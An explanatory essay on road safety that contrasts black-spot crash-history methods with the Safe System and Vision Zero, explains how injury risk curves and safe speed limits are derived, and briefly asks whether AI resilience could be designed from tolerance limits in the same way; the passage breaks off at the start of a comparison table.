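# Safe System design from human tolerance limits, and whether AI resilience can be built the same way

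## Two ways to decide where safety is needed

Road authorities cannot rebuild every road at once, so they have to decide which to fix first. Most have relied on the crash-history method, in which they count past crashes at each place and act where the count is highest. The main alternative is the Safe System, a design approach that assumes people make mistakes and keeps crash forces within what the body tolerates. It grew out of Vision Zero, a policy Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997 with the long-term goal that no one is killed or seriously injured in road traffic.

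The two approaches can give opposite answers about the same road. A kilometre of undivided country road might have a 90 km/h limit, oncoming traffic a couple of metres away, and no recorded death in the past five years. An engineer working from crash counts would put it near the bottom of the list, while one working from the Safe System would rate it as already dangerous because two cars can meet head-on there. *Vision Zero* (Tingvall and Haworth, 1999) puts the long-term ceiling for such roads at 70 km/h, assuming well-designed cars and a seat belt on every occupant. The road needs a barrier down the middle or a lower speed, regardless of its crash record.

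The clean record is only weak evidence that the stretch is safe. If it averages one death every ten years, and deaths occur independently of one another, the chance of five years without one is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. *State-of-the-art approaches to road accident black spot management and safety analysis* (Elvik, 2007) reports a similar pattern in accident counts for one-kilometre sections of Norwegian national road. Sections with no accidents in one three-year period averaged 0.17 in the next, or roughly one accident for every six sections. The counts do carry some information, since sections with five accidents in the first period averaged 3.3 in the second.

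### Why black-spot programmes run out

Engineers call a place with unusually many crashes a black spot. SWOV's *The high risk location approach*, a 2010 fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute, describes three steps for treating black spots. Staff search an area for locations with many crashes, which in Dutch practice has often meant six injury crashes in three years. They look for a pattern that would explain the crashes, and then they choose a remedy, usually a local change to the layout. The approach appeals to authorities with small budgets because they can spend the money where people are known to have been hurt.

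Crash counts at any one place rise and fall by chance, even when nothing about the place changes, so a search for the highest counts partly picks out places that were unlucky. Suppose a junction averages two injury crashes every three years. If it has six in one three-year period, it goes on the list. In the next period the count will probably drop back towards two, whether or not anyone has altered the junction. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

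Elvik constructed an example with 1,000 sites. He set each site's long-run average in advance, made 50 of them genuine black spots with an average of four accidents per period, and calculated the accident counts that chance would produce. An engineer who saw only the counts and flagged every site with four or more accidents would pick 66 sites. Only 28 of these would be genuine black spots. The other 38 would have reached four by chance, and 22 genuine black spots would be missed. Lowering the threshold to one accident would not help much, because it would flag 364 sites, 315 of them false alarms, and still miss one black spot.

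The same figures show how easily a programme can look successful without preventing any accidents. The 66 flagged sites recorded 334 accidents, but their long-run averages add up to only about 221. Accidents there would fall by about a third if the authority did nothing, and an analyst who only compared before with after would credit that fall to the roadworks. The effect is large on real roads too. Elvik studied 700 Norwegian road sections that each had at least four injury accidents in four years. They averaged 6.82 in that period and 5.16 in the next four years, a 24% fall that he attributes to regression to the mean.

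Elvik cites a London study of high-accident sites that engineers had analysed and selected for treatment but had not yet treated. Accidents at those sites fell about as much as at sites the engineers had not selected, so the selection seems to have done little to separate dangerous sites from unlucky ones. Part of the reason may be that an inspector who already knows about a string of crashes can nearly always find some fault in the road.

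This makes it hard to say how well black-spot treatment works. A Dutch evaluation of 143 locations found that injury crashes fell by about 45%, but it did not correct for chance. SWOV prefers an estimate of 18%, the average across roughly 40 studies that Elvik reviewed in 1997, and calculates that at this rate the work costs about 79% of what it saves. But Elvik (2017), in *Can evolutionary theory explain the slow development of knowledge*, points out that no evaluation before 1977 controlled for regression to the mean, and that the studies with the best controls found no effect. SWOV interprets the same review as leaving a slight benefit. If the true reduction is well below 18%, the work would cost more than it saves.

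Even a successful black-spot programme gradually runs out of places to treat. Authorities treat the worst clusters first, so the remaining ones have fewer crashes. The Netherlands had 1,909 black spots in 1987–1989 and 275 in 2006–2008, and their share of all road deaths and hospital admissions fell from 10.5% to 1.8%. SWOV calculated that treating every remaining black spot would save about two lives a year, even at the 18% rate. SWOV's later page *When is a location a “black spot”?* describes Dutch authorities increasingly ranking locations by risk indicators instead, so that they can act before crashes happen.

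The remaining crashes are hard to target because they are rare at any one place and scattered across the network. The US Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Introduction to the Systemic Safety Project Selection Tool* notes that very few rural locations have many severe crashes or continue to have them. According to FHWA's *Why the Systemic Approach?*, the locations look almost random over time, but the factors associated with severe crashes are "strikingly consistent". Engineers can therefore look for road features associated with severe crashes instead of waiting for a crash at each site. The US National Academies observe that the older method requires a crash before a site gets any improvement.

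All of these bodies would keep using crash records. FHWA recommends using both methods, and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1936* (2019) requires member states to assess their main roads primarily by examining the design, alongside an analysis of stretches where serious accidents are frequent relative to traffic.

### How Vision Zero arose

Preventive design predates 1995. Elvik describes a Swedish attempt from 1970 that called for separating pedestrians, cyclists and cars and for keeping through traffic off local streets. Scandinavian road standards adopted these principles, but the principles were very general, had little evidence behind them, and gave engineers no number to check a road against.

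In *Vision Zero*, Claes Tingvall describes how Sweden's target of zero road deaths came about. He started the policy and warns that his account is not objective. He had just become director of traffic safety at the Swedish Road Administration when the infrastructure minister, Ines Uusmann, visited on 26 January 1995. She asked how many deaths Sweden should have as its long-term target, and he said zero. That evening his director general said he did not expect a safety director who talked about zero to stay long. But the minister had liked the answer. Her background was partly in occupational safety, where an employer may not trade workers' lives for output.

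Tingvall also had some idea of how it might work. Shortly before that meeting, he had happened to walk past a researcher's presentation of a study of roundabouts. Compared with ordinary intersections, roundabouts cut a car occupant's risk of death by more than 90%, while crashes with only minor injuries declined little, if at all. Drivers still made mistakes and hit each other, but at speeds and angles where the car could absorb the impact. Tingvall and Haworth later concluded that a safe intersection might have more accidents than a less safe one.

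He presented the ideas at the national road safety conference in Tylösand without asking his fellow directors, who were not pleased. One proposal was to put a cable barrier down the middle of wide undivided roads. Sweden had over 4,000 km of these roads, all 13 metres across, with high speeds and many deaths. *Origin and Background Vision Zero*, a chronology by the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket), lists government inquiries from autumn 1995, a ministry memorandum, and then a bill, which parliament passed by a large majority in autumn 1997. Economists objected from early on that the policy ruled out weighing safety against cost.

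Belin, Johansson and colleagues (1997), in *The Vision Zero and its Consequences*, published an extract from the memorandum, and it sets out the premises quite plainly. Existing policy relied on road users who obeyed the rules and always made the right decision. People do not behave like that, and on the roads of the time one wrong decision could kill several of them. Railways and airlines had started from the opposite assumption, that the system itself must prevent serious injury, and the memorandum's figures for the early 1990s show the gap: 5.8 deaths per billion kilometres for car drivers, 0.07 for trains and none for commercial airlines. (Professional operators account for some of that difference, as the memorandum concedes.)

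The next premise is that bodies are fragile in a way that engineers can measure. The memorandum makes the violence a body can tolerate "the basic parameter in the design of the road transport system". Traffic must therefore slow down until the road and its vehicles protect people well enough for it to go faster. The aim is also narrower than the name suggests, since Trafikverket's *This is Vision Zero* treats death and lifelong injury, rather than accidents as such, as the problem.

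The principle of responsibility caused the most argument. Road users must follow the rules, but the designers of the system are ultimately responsible for how safe it is. If users break the rules through ignorance, unwillingness or inability, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths. Tingvall remembers this principle going in and out of the draft from one day to the next. It has remained more a moral rule than a legal one. Belin, who co-wrote the 1997 extract, later found that Swedish policy had put little of it into formal legislation.

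The Netherlands developed a similar approach in parallel, called Sustainable Safety, which dates from 1992. SWOV's *Sustainable Road Safety* summarises it as designing the traffic environment to rule out serious crashes, for people who are vulnerable, make mistakes and sometimes break the rules on purpose. International Transport Forum's *Zero Road Deaths and Serious Injuries* (2016) says both countries changed approach because decades of falling road deaths were levelling out, and education and enforcement no longer delivered progress. The name "Safe System" came from Australia. Tingvall moved there in 1998 and found that the head of Victoria's road authority hated the idea of Vision Zero, so the authority's safety director gave it a less provocative name. The premises have changed little since. National Academies' *Applying the Safe System Approach to Transportation Planning, Design, and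 Operations* (2025) presents the same premises to American engineers and adds that a system needs backups for when one protection fails.

### Limits, caps and the AI case

Defining a few terms makes it easier to ask whether the method could work beyond roads. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the kinetic energy of moving vehicles. Exposure here means how much of the damaging quantity reaches the person or system at risk, such as the force of a crash on a driver. (Road statisticians also use the word for the amount of travel.) The tolerance limit is the level of that quantity above which serious harm becomes unacceptably likely. For human bodies, researchers estimate it from injury risk curves, which give the probability of a stated injury at each crash severity. An exposure cap is a rule that keeps the damaging quantity below the limit. A speed limit is one example, and a rate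 limit on requests to a computer system could be another.

AI resilience is the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm associated with AI. These systems include power grids, markets, courts and public agencies.

Someone deciding where AI resilience is most needed might start by collecting past incidents, much as a black-spot programme collects crashes. The record would probably mislead them more than crash counts mislead a road engineer. Serious incidents are few compared with the number of institutions they could strike, so most institutions have a clean record, which means about as little as the country road's. Many incidents also go unreported. A firm that loses money to a cloned voice has little reason to advertise it, and some victims never learn that AI played a part. Road data has a similar gap, since Dutch police register very few of the crashes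 that damage only property. A harder problem is that the source of the harm keeps changing. A junction that was dangerous three years ago usually has the same layout today, while the models and attacks behind a three-year-old incident have mostly been replaced by others with different abilities and costs. Black-spot programmes commonly pool three to five years of crashes to steady the numbers, but pooling AI incidents for that long would mix several generations of models. Old incidents can still show what kinds of harm are possible, but they are a poor guide to where the next ones will happen.

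Sweden's engineers could work without a crash record because they could design for the forces a human body can withstand. Those forces stay roughly the same from one decade to the next, even as cars and roads change. It is much less clear that a court or a benefits office has a similar limit, since its staff can work late, lower their standards or use AI themselves. Do the systems that AI strains have tolerance limits that people can measure in advance, and do those limits stay stable long enough to design around?

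## How the human body's tolerance of a crash is measured

Researchers know roughly how severe a crash the human body can survive, and that knowledge has stayed useful for decades. But the numbers come from data on many past injuries and are less exact than a figure on a speed limit sign suggests.

### Energy, delta-v and injury

A moving car carries kinetic energy equal to ½mv², where m is its mass in kilograms and v its speed in metres per second. A 1,500 kg car carries about 145 kilojoules at 50 km/h and, because speed is squared, four times as much at 100 km/h. *Research Synthesis for AB 2363 Zero Traffic Fatalities Task Force* (Grembek, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a review for California's transport agency, describes safe design as a series of buffers. Brakes, a wide shoulder, the crumpling front of the car and the seat belt each absorb or redirect some of the energy before it reaches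 a person.

The car's total energy is only a rough guide to what its occupants go through, so most researchers use delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the crash. It depends on the masses of both vehicles. If two cars meet head-on and do not bounce apart, conservation of momentum gives

delta-v of car 1 = closing speed × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

where the closing speed is the sum of the two cars' speeds. Two identical cars that each hit at 60 km/h both have a delta-v of 60 km/h. If one weighs 1,500 kg and the other 2,500 kg, the lighter car's delta-v is 75 km/h and the heavier car's is 45 km/h. A pedestrian weighs so little by comparison that the car barely slows, and the person's delta-v is close to the car's full speed, as the Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) explains.

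Delta-v predicts injury best, but a road authority can only limit travel speed, the speed before the driver reacts. Impact speed, the speed at the moment of collision, is lower than travel speed if the driver or the car brakes in time. Much of the confusion in this field comes from comparing figures that use different measures of speed.

Researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 for a minor injury to 6 for one that doctors cannot currently treat. A person's MAIS is the grade of their worst injury, and MAIS3+ means that this injury was grade 3 (serious) or higher. The scale misses some lasting harm. The Road Safety Foundation, a British charity, notes that some life-changing leg injuries count only as grade 2, and that a grade 1 neck injury can have long-term effects. In *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle*, Rizzi, Boström and colleagues cite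 a 10% risk of long-term whiplash symptoms in rear-end crashes at a delta-v (change in velocity) of only 15 km/h.

### Where the evidence comes from

Tests on volunteers can show what people tolerate without injury, but researchers cannot ethically continue them until someone is injured. John Paul Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, went further than most volunteers in 1954, when he rode a rocket sled at about 1,000 km/h, stopped in 1.4 seconds, and recovered. To study injuries, researchers struck or decelerated donated bodies while measuring the forces, then examined them for broken bones and torn organs. Most donors were old, and a dead body has no muscle tension or blood pressure, so the results do not apply directly to a 30-year-old driver.

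Crash-test dummies make the measurement repeatable. Engineers convert a dummy's sensor readings into a risk of injury, using formulas derived largely from the tests on donated bodies. The AAA Foundation, an American road safety charity, ran three crash tests with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. At 40 mph (64 km/h) the readings corresponded to a 15% risk of serious injury, and at 50 mph (80 km/h) to 59%. Each test covers one car, one angle and one size of body, whereas real crashes vary in all three.

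Researchers therefore have to get the rest of the data from real crashes. Many cars carry an event data recorder, which saves the car's speed in the seconds before a crash. Ponte, Elsegood and Doecke (2021), in *Injury risk and delta-V*, downloaded data from the recorders of 316 crashed vehicles in South Australia and matched it to police and hospital records. Of the 421 occupants, 70% had no injuries and only 2%, or about eight people, were admitted to hospital. Because so few occupants are seriously hurt, researchers need data from many crashes to draw conclusions about serious injury.

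The German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS) is one of the largest studies of its kind. *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads* (Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Police around Dresden and Hanover alert a team when a crash has injured at least one person. The team goes to the scene, records up to 3,500 details and later reconstructs the crash. The study adds about 2,000 crashes a year.

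Without a recorder, investigators have to estimate the speed. In pedestrian crashes they mostly measure how far the car braked after the impact (d), estimate its deceleration (a), and calculate v = √(2ad). A car that braked at 7 m/s² for 15 metres was travelling at about 52 km/h when it hit the person. In *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, Rosén and Sander judge that these estimates typically have a random error of around 15%. They found that random errors flatten the risk curve somewhat, but it remains usable. A consistent error in one direction would be worse, because it would shift the whole curve.

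### From crash records to a risk curve

Suppose a researcher has several hundred crashes, with an impact speed for each and a yes or no for serious injury. At most speeds some people came out badly and others did not, so no single speed divides the two groups. Logistic regression instead fits an S-shaped curve for the probability of injury:

P(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a − bv))

Here b sets how steeply the risk rises with speed, and a shifts the curve left or right. Each extra km/h multiplies the odds of injury, P/(1 − P), by e^b. Software finds the values of a and b that make the recorded pattern of injuries most probable.

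Rosén and Sander started from a curve for pedestrian deaths based on 490 German crashes, 36 of them fatal, with a = −6.9 and b = 0.090. The curve gives a 1.5% risk of death at 30 km/h and about 8% at 50 km/h.

The most useful curves for people inside cars come from *Impact speed and the risk of serious injury in vehicle crashes* (Doecke, Baldock and colleagues, 2020). The paper used data from event data recorders in 1,274 vehicles in American crashes and fitted a separate curve to each type of impact. In head-on crashes, the risk of serious injury reached 1% at 28 km/h. Rizzi and colleagues also quote 10% at 53 km/h and 50% at 76 km/h. Impact speed here means half the closing speed, which equals each car's delta-v if the two cars are identical.

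A logistic curve fitted to those three points, rather than to the original crash records, is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.096(v − 76)))

At 76 km/h the exponent is zero and the risk is 50%. At 60 km/h the exponent is 0.096 × 16, or 1.54, so the risk is 1 / (1 + 4.65), or about 18%. At 70 km/h it is about 36%. Going from 53 to 70 km/h more than triples the risk, but the curve rises smoothly, so its shape gives no single speed at which a crash stops being tolerable.

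(Rizzi and colleagues credit these figures to a later paper from the same group, Doecke, Dutschke and colleagues (2021), in *Travel speed and the risk of serious injury in vehicle crashes*. That paper is about travel speed, and it puts the 1% risk in a head-on crash at only 17 km/h. The figure is probably so low because it counts one vehicle's speed, and a slow car can meet a fast one.)

### Why "safe" usually means a 10% risk

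Since the risk never quite reaches zero, defining a safe speed means deciding how much risk is acceptable. Most researchers call a speed safe if a crash at that speed carries no more than a 10% risk of a MAIS3+ injury. They use MAIS3+ because that is how the European Commission defines serious injury. Lubbe and colleagues chose 10% to avoid the bottom end of the risk curve, which rests on very few cases because serious injuries at low speeds are rare.

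That is a reason to trust the number, but not to accept a 10% risk. If every crash happened at the speed that carries this risk, one in ten would still kill or seriously injure someone, which is hard to reconcile with a policy called Vision Zero. Lubbe and colleagues agree that a policy of zero deaths and serious injuries needs a target much closer to zero. Doecke (2023), in *Towards updated safe speeds using new speed-injury risk curves*, treats the acceptable risk as unknown and uses risks between 2% and 5% in his examples.

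On the head-on curve above, accepting a 5% risk instead of 10% lowers the safe impact speed from 53 to 45 km/h, and accepting only 2% lowers it to about 35 km/h. The choice of injury severity has an even larger effect. Lubbe and colleagues put the 10% risk of a MAIS3+ injury in a head-on crash at 75 km/h, but the 10% risk of a MAIS2+ injury, which includes moderate injuries, at 25 km/h. Crash data can show the risk at each speed, but setting the limit requires a judgement about how much harm to allow.

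### How much the limit varies

Even with the convention fixed, the limit depends on who is in the crash and how they are hit. In 2025, Campolettano, Scanlon and colleagues published new limits through the driverless-car company Waymo in *TARGET setting for high severity collisions*, all at a 10% risk of MAIS3+. They used data from German crashes for people outside cars and American crashes for people inside them. The limit is an impact speed of 34 km/h for a pedestrian and 49 km/h for a cyclist or motorcyclist. For car occupants, it is a closing speed of 73 km/h when another car strikes the side they are sitting on, 99 km/h in a frontal collision and 126 km/h in a rear-end one.

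The frontal figure works out at about 50 km/h for each of two identical cars, close to the 53 km/h from Doecke and colleagues. Both figures are based on American crashes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Road Safety Foundation's review includes an Australian estimate of 30 km/h for head-on crashes, while Lubbe and colleagues estimated 75 km/h from the German data, with a 95% interval from 65 to 90. The estimates differ partly because the cars differed and partly because the studies counted different crashes. A cautious designer would use the lower end of the range.

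Head-on crashes are especially dangerous at a given speed. In his doctoral thesis, *The relationship between speed and the risk of serious injury*, Doecke (2023) found that this is partly because more of the car's travel speed turns into delta-v. In a rear-end crash, both cars are usually moving the same way, so much of their speed doesn't contribute to delta-v.

The limit falls considerably with age. Lubbe and colleagues cite an American study in which the risk of at least a moderate injury in a head-on crash reached 50% at 62 km/h for people over 65, and at 82 km/h for younger people. Their own curves describe occupants with an average age of 44, and they accept that a safe speed for 80-year-olds would be substantially lower. They suggest that, if technology cannot compensate for this difference, an age limit for car occupants or much lower speed limits might be better than the present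 situation.

Their evidence on sex differences is more limited. Their sample was almost evenly split between men and women, but they fitted one curve to both, so it can't show whether the two differ. For whiplash, Rizzi and colleagues list sex, height and seating position among the factors that may change the risk.

How badly a given speed injures a pedestrian also depends on the vehicle. Monfort and Mueller (2025), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 pedestrian crashes to see how speed and the height of the vehicle's front end together affect injury risk. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade magazine, reported their finding that the risk of serious injury rises from 9% at 15 mph (24 km/h) to 52% at 35 mph (56 km/h) when the vehicle is a car of typical height. With a typical pickup truck, it rises from 11% to 91% over the same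 range.

### How biased samples distorted the curves

A pedestrian struck at 50 km/h has about a 10% chance of dying, according to Rosén and Sander. Earlier estimates ranged from 40% to 90% because they relied on data that heavily over-represented severe crashes. Police and hospitals are more likely to record a death than a minor injury. *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk* (Rosén, Stigson and Sander, 2011) found this bias in every paper written before 2000.

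*The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how a sample with too many deaths overstates the risk. Suppose 10 of a country's 100 pedestrian crashes are fatal. A researcher who obtains records of 20 crashes, 3 of them fatal, would calculate a 15% risk of death instead of 10%. The usual remedy is to weight the cases so that the sample matches national statistics. Each fatal crash in the sample would count as 3.3 crashes (10/3) and each non-fatal one as 5.3 (90/17), which brings the calculated risk back to 10%.

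Hussain and colleagues then pooled the published studies and found a 10% risk of death at 37 km/h and 50% at 59 km/h. Their curve implies a risk of just under 30% at 50 km/h, about three times the figure Rosén and Sander give. Only five of the twenty studies used weighted samples, so the pooled curve may still be too high. Even after weighting, 50 km/h is not a safe speed. The AAA Foundation weighted its American pedestrian data and still found a 50% risk of severe injury at 31 mph (50 km/h).

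The data also often leave out crashes in which nobody was injured. GIDAS investigates only crashes with a suspected injury, so it misses most harmless low-speed crashes. This makes low speeds look more dangerous than they are. It also flattens the curve, which can then reach 10% at a higher speed, so high speeds may look safer than they are.

Lubbe and colleagues tried to correct for the missing crashes. They assumed that GIDAS misses very few crashes at high speeds, looked at how the number of no-injury crashes falls off there, and extended that pattern down to low speeds. To allow for uncertainty, they did this 50 times with slightly different patterns and refitted the curves. For side impacts next to the occupant, the speed at which the risk of MAIS3+ injury reaches 10% fell from 140 to 70 km/h. An authority using the uncorrected curve would have set a limit twice as high. The correction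 is fairly rough, since for these side impacts it rests on only 17 recorded no-injury crashes, but 70 km/h is far more believable than 140. It is also close to the 71 km/h that Doecke and colleagues found for side impacts in American data.

Some influential curves cannot be checked this way. In 2005 the Swedish engineer Per Wramborg published three graphs of the risk of death in pedestrian, side and head-on crashes, and road authorities have reproduced them ever since. Grembek and colleagues note that his paper gives no sources for them.

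### What carries over to a road with no crashes

Apart from the tests on volunteers and donated bodies, all of this evidence comes from people getting hurt. Nobody could estimate the risk of a head-on crash at 60 km/h until enough people had been in one. In that sense, the Safe System depends on crash records just as the crash-history method does, although it can use evidence from deaths on other roads to fix a road before anyone dies there.

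However, a crash count from those records describes one junction and is little help at another, where the layout and traffic are different. An injury risk curve gives the chance of injury at a given crash severity. Because people at different junctions are about equally fragile, a curve based on crashes in one place can be used to set a limit for a road that has never had a crash.

Lubbe and colleagues used German crashes to produce curves of this kind for Sweden, because Sweden's crash database records the speed limit at each crash but not the speed of the cars. They first checked that the two countries were similar enough. The median age of car occupants in the crash records was 46 in Germany and 45 in Sweden, and the cars differed in age by about a year. German cars were about 200 kg lighter, but the spread of weights was similar. They concluded that the German curves would be reasonably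 accurate for Sweden.

A limit stated as an impact speed depends on both the person and the car, so researchers had to check the cars as well as the people. Lubbe and colleagues write that what the human body can take is "not expected to change suddenly", but what a car can absorb does change. Their curves apply only to people wearing seat belts in cars with good safety ratings. Monfort and Mueller argue that a risk curve is useful only if its data represent the vehicles now on the road. The Road Safety Foundation makes a similar point about populations, which become more fragile on average as they age, even if no individual is unusually fragile for their age.

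The curves go out of date slowly. The Road Safety Foundation expects many of the car models on the road today to remain in use for another twenty years or more, and a population's average age changes by only a few years in a decade. Researchers therefore have time to collect data on new crashes and refit the curves before the old limits become badly wrong.

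## How a safe speed is calculated from injury tolerance

An injury risk curve shows how dangerous a crash is at each impact speed, but a speed limit applies to cars that have not hit anything yet. To get from one to the other, engineers list the kinds of crash that a road still allows and choose a tolerable impact speed for each. They then add the speed that a car should lose between the first sign of danger and the collision. The crash type with the lowest total sets the limit:

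safe travel speed = lowest total, across all possible crash types, of (tolerable impact speed + speed lost before impact)

The tolerable impact speed already includes the protection from seat belts, airbags and crumple zones, because the curves describe belted people in well-built cars. Braking adds to the speed lost before impact, as does clear ground beside the road, where a car that has left its lane can slow down before it reaches a tree.

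Engineers can also raise the safe speed by eliminating a type of crash. If head-on crashes determine the speed limit on a country road, engineers can rule them out with a barrier down the middle. The limit can then rise to the safe speed for the next-worst type of crash.

### The 1999 speeds

The best-known results are the long-term maximum speeds that Tingvall and Haworth published in 1999:

| Type of road or place | Maximum travel speed |
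|---|---|
| Cars and pedestrians can collide | 30 km/h |
| Cars can hit each other from the side, as at an intersection | 50 km/h |
| Cars can meet head-on | 70 km/h |
| Neither side nor head-on crashes between cars are possible | 100+ km/h |

These speeds are tolerable impact speeds, with no allowance for braking. They are safe only if certain assumptions, called boundary conditions, hold. Everyone in the car must wear a seat belt, drivers must keep to the limit, and the car must meet the best safety standard of its day. Rizzi and colleagues specify that standard as four stars, then the top rating in Europe's crash-test programme.

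Tingvall and Haworth proposed cars that would not start for an unbelted or drunk driver, and devices to limit the car's speed, because they did not want to rely on drivers' goodwill. But their speeds make no explicit allowance for older people, and the 70 km/h figure covers only crashes between cars. They doubted that a car could ever protect its occupants in a fast head-on crash with a truck.

When they published the table, no data existed to validate it. Rizzi and colleagues, who include Tingvall himself, describe the speeds as aspirations for how cars, roads and drivers might work together. Later attempts to validate the speeds failed because the speed data were incomplete and individual car models differed too much in safety.

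Newer risk curves support some of the speeds better than others. Truong, Strandroth and colleagues (2022), in *Utilising Human Crash Tolerance to Design an Interim and Ultimate Safe System*, write that the original speeds allowed at least a 10% risk of death. For pedestrians, the risk of death turned out to be much lower. But the studies they reviewed put a 10% risk of serious injury at 20 or 30 km/h, so 30 km/h is still a reasonable ceiling for preventing serious injury rather than death. The head-on speed is harder to defend, since the risk of serious injury at that speed is above one in three on the American curve from Doecke and colleagues.

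### Counting the brakes

By 2011, carmakers were developing systems that brake automatically when a crash is imminent. Volvo and Sweden's road authority had signed an agreement in 2008 to work out which dangers the car should handle and which the road should. *Cars Are Driven on Roads, Joint Visions and Modern Technologies* describes the early results. Eugensson, Ivarsson and colleagues proposed a speed limit of 40 km/h near pedestrians. The car would brake to 30 km/h before impact, and its soft front would protect the pedestrian at that speed.

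For head-on crashes, they made the car responsible up to 80 km/h. On any faster road, the road authority would have to make such crashes impossible, for example with a wire-rope barrier. Lubbe and colleagues split the 80 km/h into 60 km/h that the car's structure and restraints can manage and 20 km/h that the car loses by braking. For side impacts, the figures are 55 and 15 km/h, for a total of 70 km/h.

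The permitted speed on an undivided road therefore rose from 70 to 80 km/h, even though the impact speed engineers would accept fell from 70 to 60 km/h. Braking accounted for the whole increase. In 2011 this was mostly a forecast, since the proposal assumed a five-star car of model year 2020 and nobody yet knew what equipment such a car would have.

Eugensson and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to dividing the work this way. They wanted to avoid protecting people twice against the same crash, because a car designed for a narrower range of crashes could be lighter and cheaper. But road building often runs late. If carmakers design only for crashes below 80 km/h and the barriers for faster roads arrive ten years late, people on those roads are unprotected in the meantime. Some overlap would save more lives during the transition.

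Sweden has since used the 80 km/h figure to lower speed limits. According to Lubbe and colleagues, the country has cut limits from 90 to 80 km/h on roads where cars can meet head-on, while roads with a median barrier can have limits of up to 120 km/h.

### Speeds for the cars of 2030

Rizzi and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023 for cars of model year 2030 and later, which they expect to set the minimum standard on Swedish roads by about 2050. Seven experts discussed each crash type until they agreed. They consulted published injury data but describe their method as mostly logical deduction rather than analysis of crash data. Two of the paper's authors worked for Autoliv and Veoneer, which supplied safety equipment to carmakers, so the group may have been inclined to expect a lot from it.

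Rizzi and colleagues assume that a 2030 car will not go faster than the speed at which it can stop within the distance it covers in three seconds, and that the driver cannot override this limit. They also assume that it slows down automatically on slippery roads or where something blocks its view. Today's cars are some way from this. Speed assistance has been mandatory for new vehicle types since 2022, according to *Euro NCAP* (2026), a news item from the European Transport Safety Council. But Euro NCAP, the programme that awards the star ratings, did not introduce on-road checks of whether cars have the correct speed limit until 2026. Rizzi and colleagues concede that nobody knows how, or whether, a binding version will arrive.

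For two cars meeting head-on, the group kept 80 km/h, the sum of 60 and 20. The 60 relies on a prediction that cars will improve, since the risk of serious injury at that speed is well above 10% on the American curve. The 20 comes from a calculation in which both cars detect the danger one second before impact. Two cars each travelling at 80 km/h would then hit at about 58 km/h. Rizzi and colleagues warn that the gain will be much smaller when a car swerves at the last moment or when only the corners of the cars collide.

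A truck changes the result because it is so heavy that it barely slows in the collision, which makes the car's delta-v close to the full closing speed. To keep delta-v to 60 km/h, each vehicle can be travelling at no more than 30 km/h on impact. Allowing for 20 km/h of braking before impact gives a speed limit of 50 km/h.

At intersections, the group assumed no speed reduction from braking, because a car's forward-looking sensors often detect crossing traffic too late. They accepted a delta-v of 40 km/h for the struck car and considered cars weighing between 1,500 and 3,500 kg. If the heaviest of these hits the lightest at 60 km/h, the struck car's delta-v is 60 × 3,500 / 5,000, or 42 km/h, which is close to their limit. They therefore recommended 60 km/h where only cars cross, and 40 km/h where there are trucks or motorcycles. They acknowledge that even 40 km/h may not keep the risk to motorcyclists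 very low.

Several of these crashes can be possible on the same country road, and the one with the lowest safe speed sets the limit. Suppose a Swedish road has no barriers, a few metres of clear ground on each side, some trucks, and moose in the forest. The safe speed for a head-on crash between two cars is 80 km/h. For running off the road it is 60 km/h, because a car that leaves the road at that speed can slow to about 30 before it reaches a tree, which is roughly the speed at which Euro NCAP tests side impacts with a pole. For hitting a moose it is also 60 km/h, or 80 if the authority clears the roadside so that drivers can see the animal in time. For a crash with a truck it is only 50 km/h, so the limit for the road is 50, and fencing out the moose would not raise it.

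The group set the tolerable impact speed for pedestrians at zero, because even a gentle collision can knock someone over, and hitting the ground can cause a serious injury. A car near pedestrians must therefore be able to stop before it reaches them.

Their final recommended speeds are 5–7 km/h in pedestrian areas, 40 km/h on city streets with mixed traffic and clear views, 50–80 km/h on roads without barriers, and 100 km/h or more on roads with continuous barriers down the middle and along the sides.

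### Stopping from 40 km/h

Calculating a car's stopping distance shows why the same car might be safe at 40 km/h on one street but only at walking pace on the next. At 40 km/h, a car covers 11.1 metres per second. Rizzi and colleagues assume a delay of about 0.5 seconds between detecting a danger and braking fully, during which the car travels 5.6 metres. At 8.8 m/s², which the Road Safety Foundation quotes as the maximum deceleration in the head-on calculation, the car needs another v²/2a = 11.1² / 17.6 = 7.0 metres to stop. In total, it travels 12.6 metres and takes just under 1.8 seconds to stop.

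In three seconds at 40 km/h, the car would cover 33 metres, so it can stop with about 20 metres to spare. More generally, a car with a half-second delay can stop within three seconds' travel if

0.5v + v²/2a ≤ 3v, which simplifies to v ≤ 5a

With a deceleration of 8.8 m/s², the highest permissible speed is 44 m/s, or 158 km/h, so the three-second rule hardly restricts anyone on a dry road. Road grip is also a boundary condition, and it can change overnight. If snow reduces the deceleration to 2 m/s², the highest permissible speed falls to 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, and a car travelling at 40 km/h could no longer stop in time.

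The calculation only helps if the car detects the pedestrian early enough. Truong and colleagues consider a child who runs out from behind a parked car less than half a second before impact. Automatic braking could then reduce the impact speed by at most 10 to 15 km/h, so a car travelling at 40 km/h would still hit the child at 25 km/h or more. They recommend a limit of 10 km/h in areas where pedestrians have priority. Rizzi and colleagues recommend 5–7 km/h wherever parked cars or other obstacles hide people near the road.

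With an open view, the safe speed depends mainly on how far a pedestrian can get while the car is stopping. Someone running at 10 km/h covers 4.9 metres in 1.8 seconds. Truong and colleagues likewise calculate that a 40 km/h street needs either a fence or about 5 metres between the pavement and the nearest lane. Few existing city streets have that much room, so the 40 km/h recommendation applies to fewer places than it might seem.

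### Why the permitted speed keeps changing

The three Swedish proposals make different allowances for impact and braking:

| Crash type | Tingvall and Haworth, 1999 | Eugensson and colleagues, 2011 | Rizzi and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
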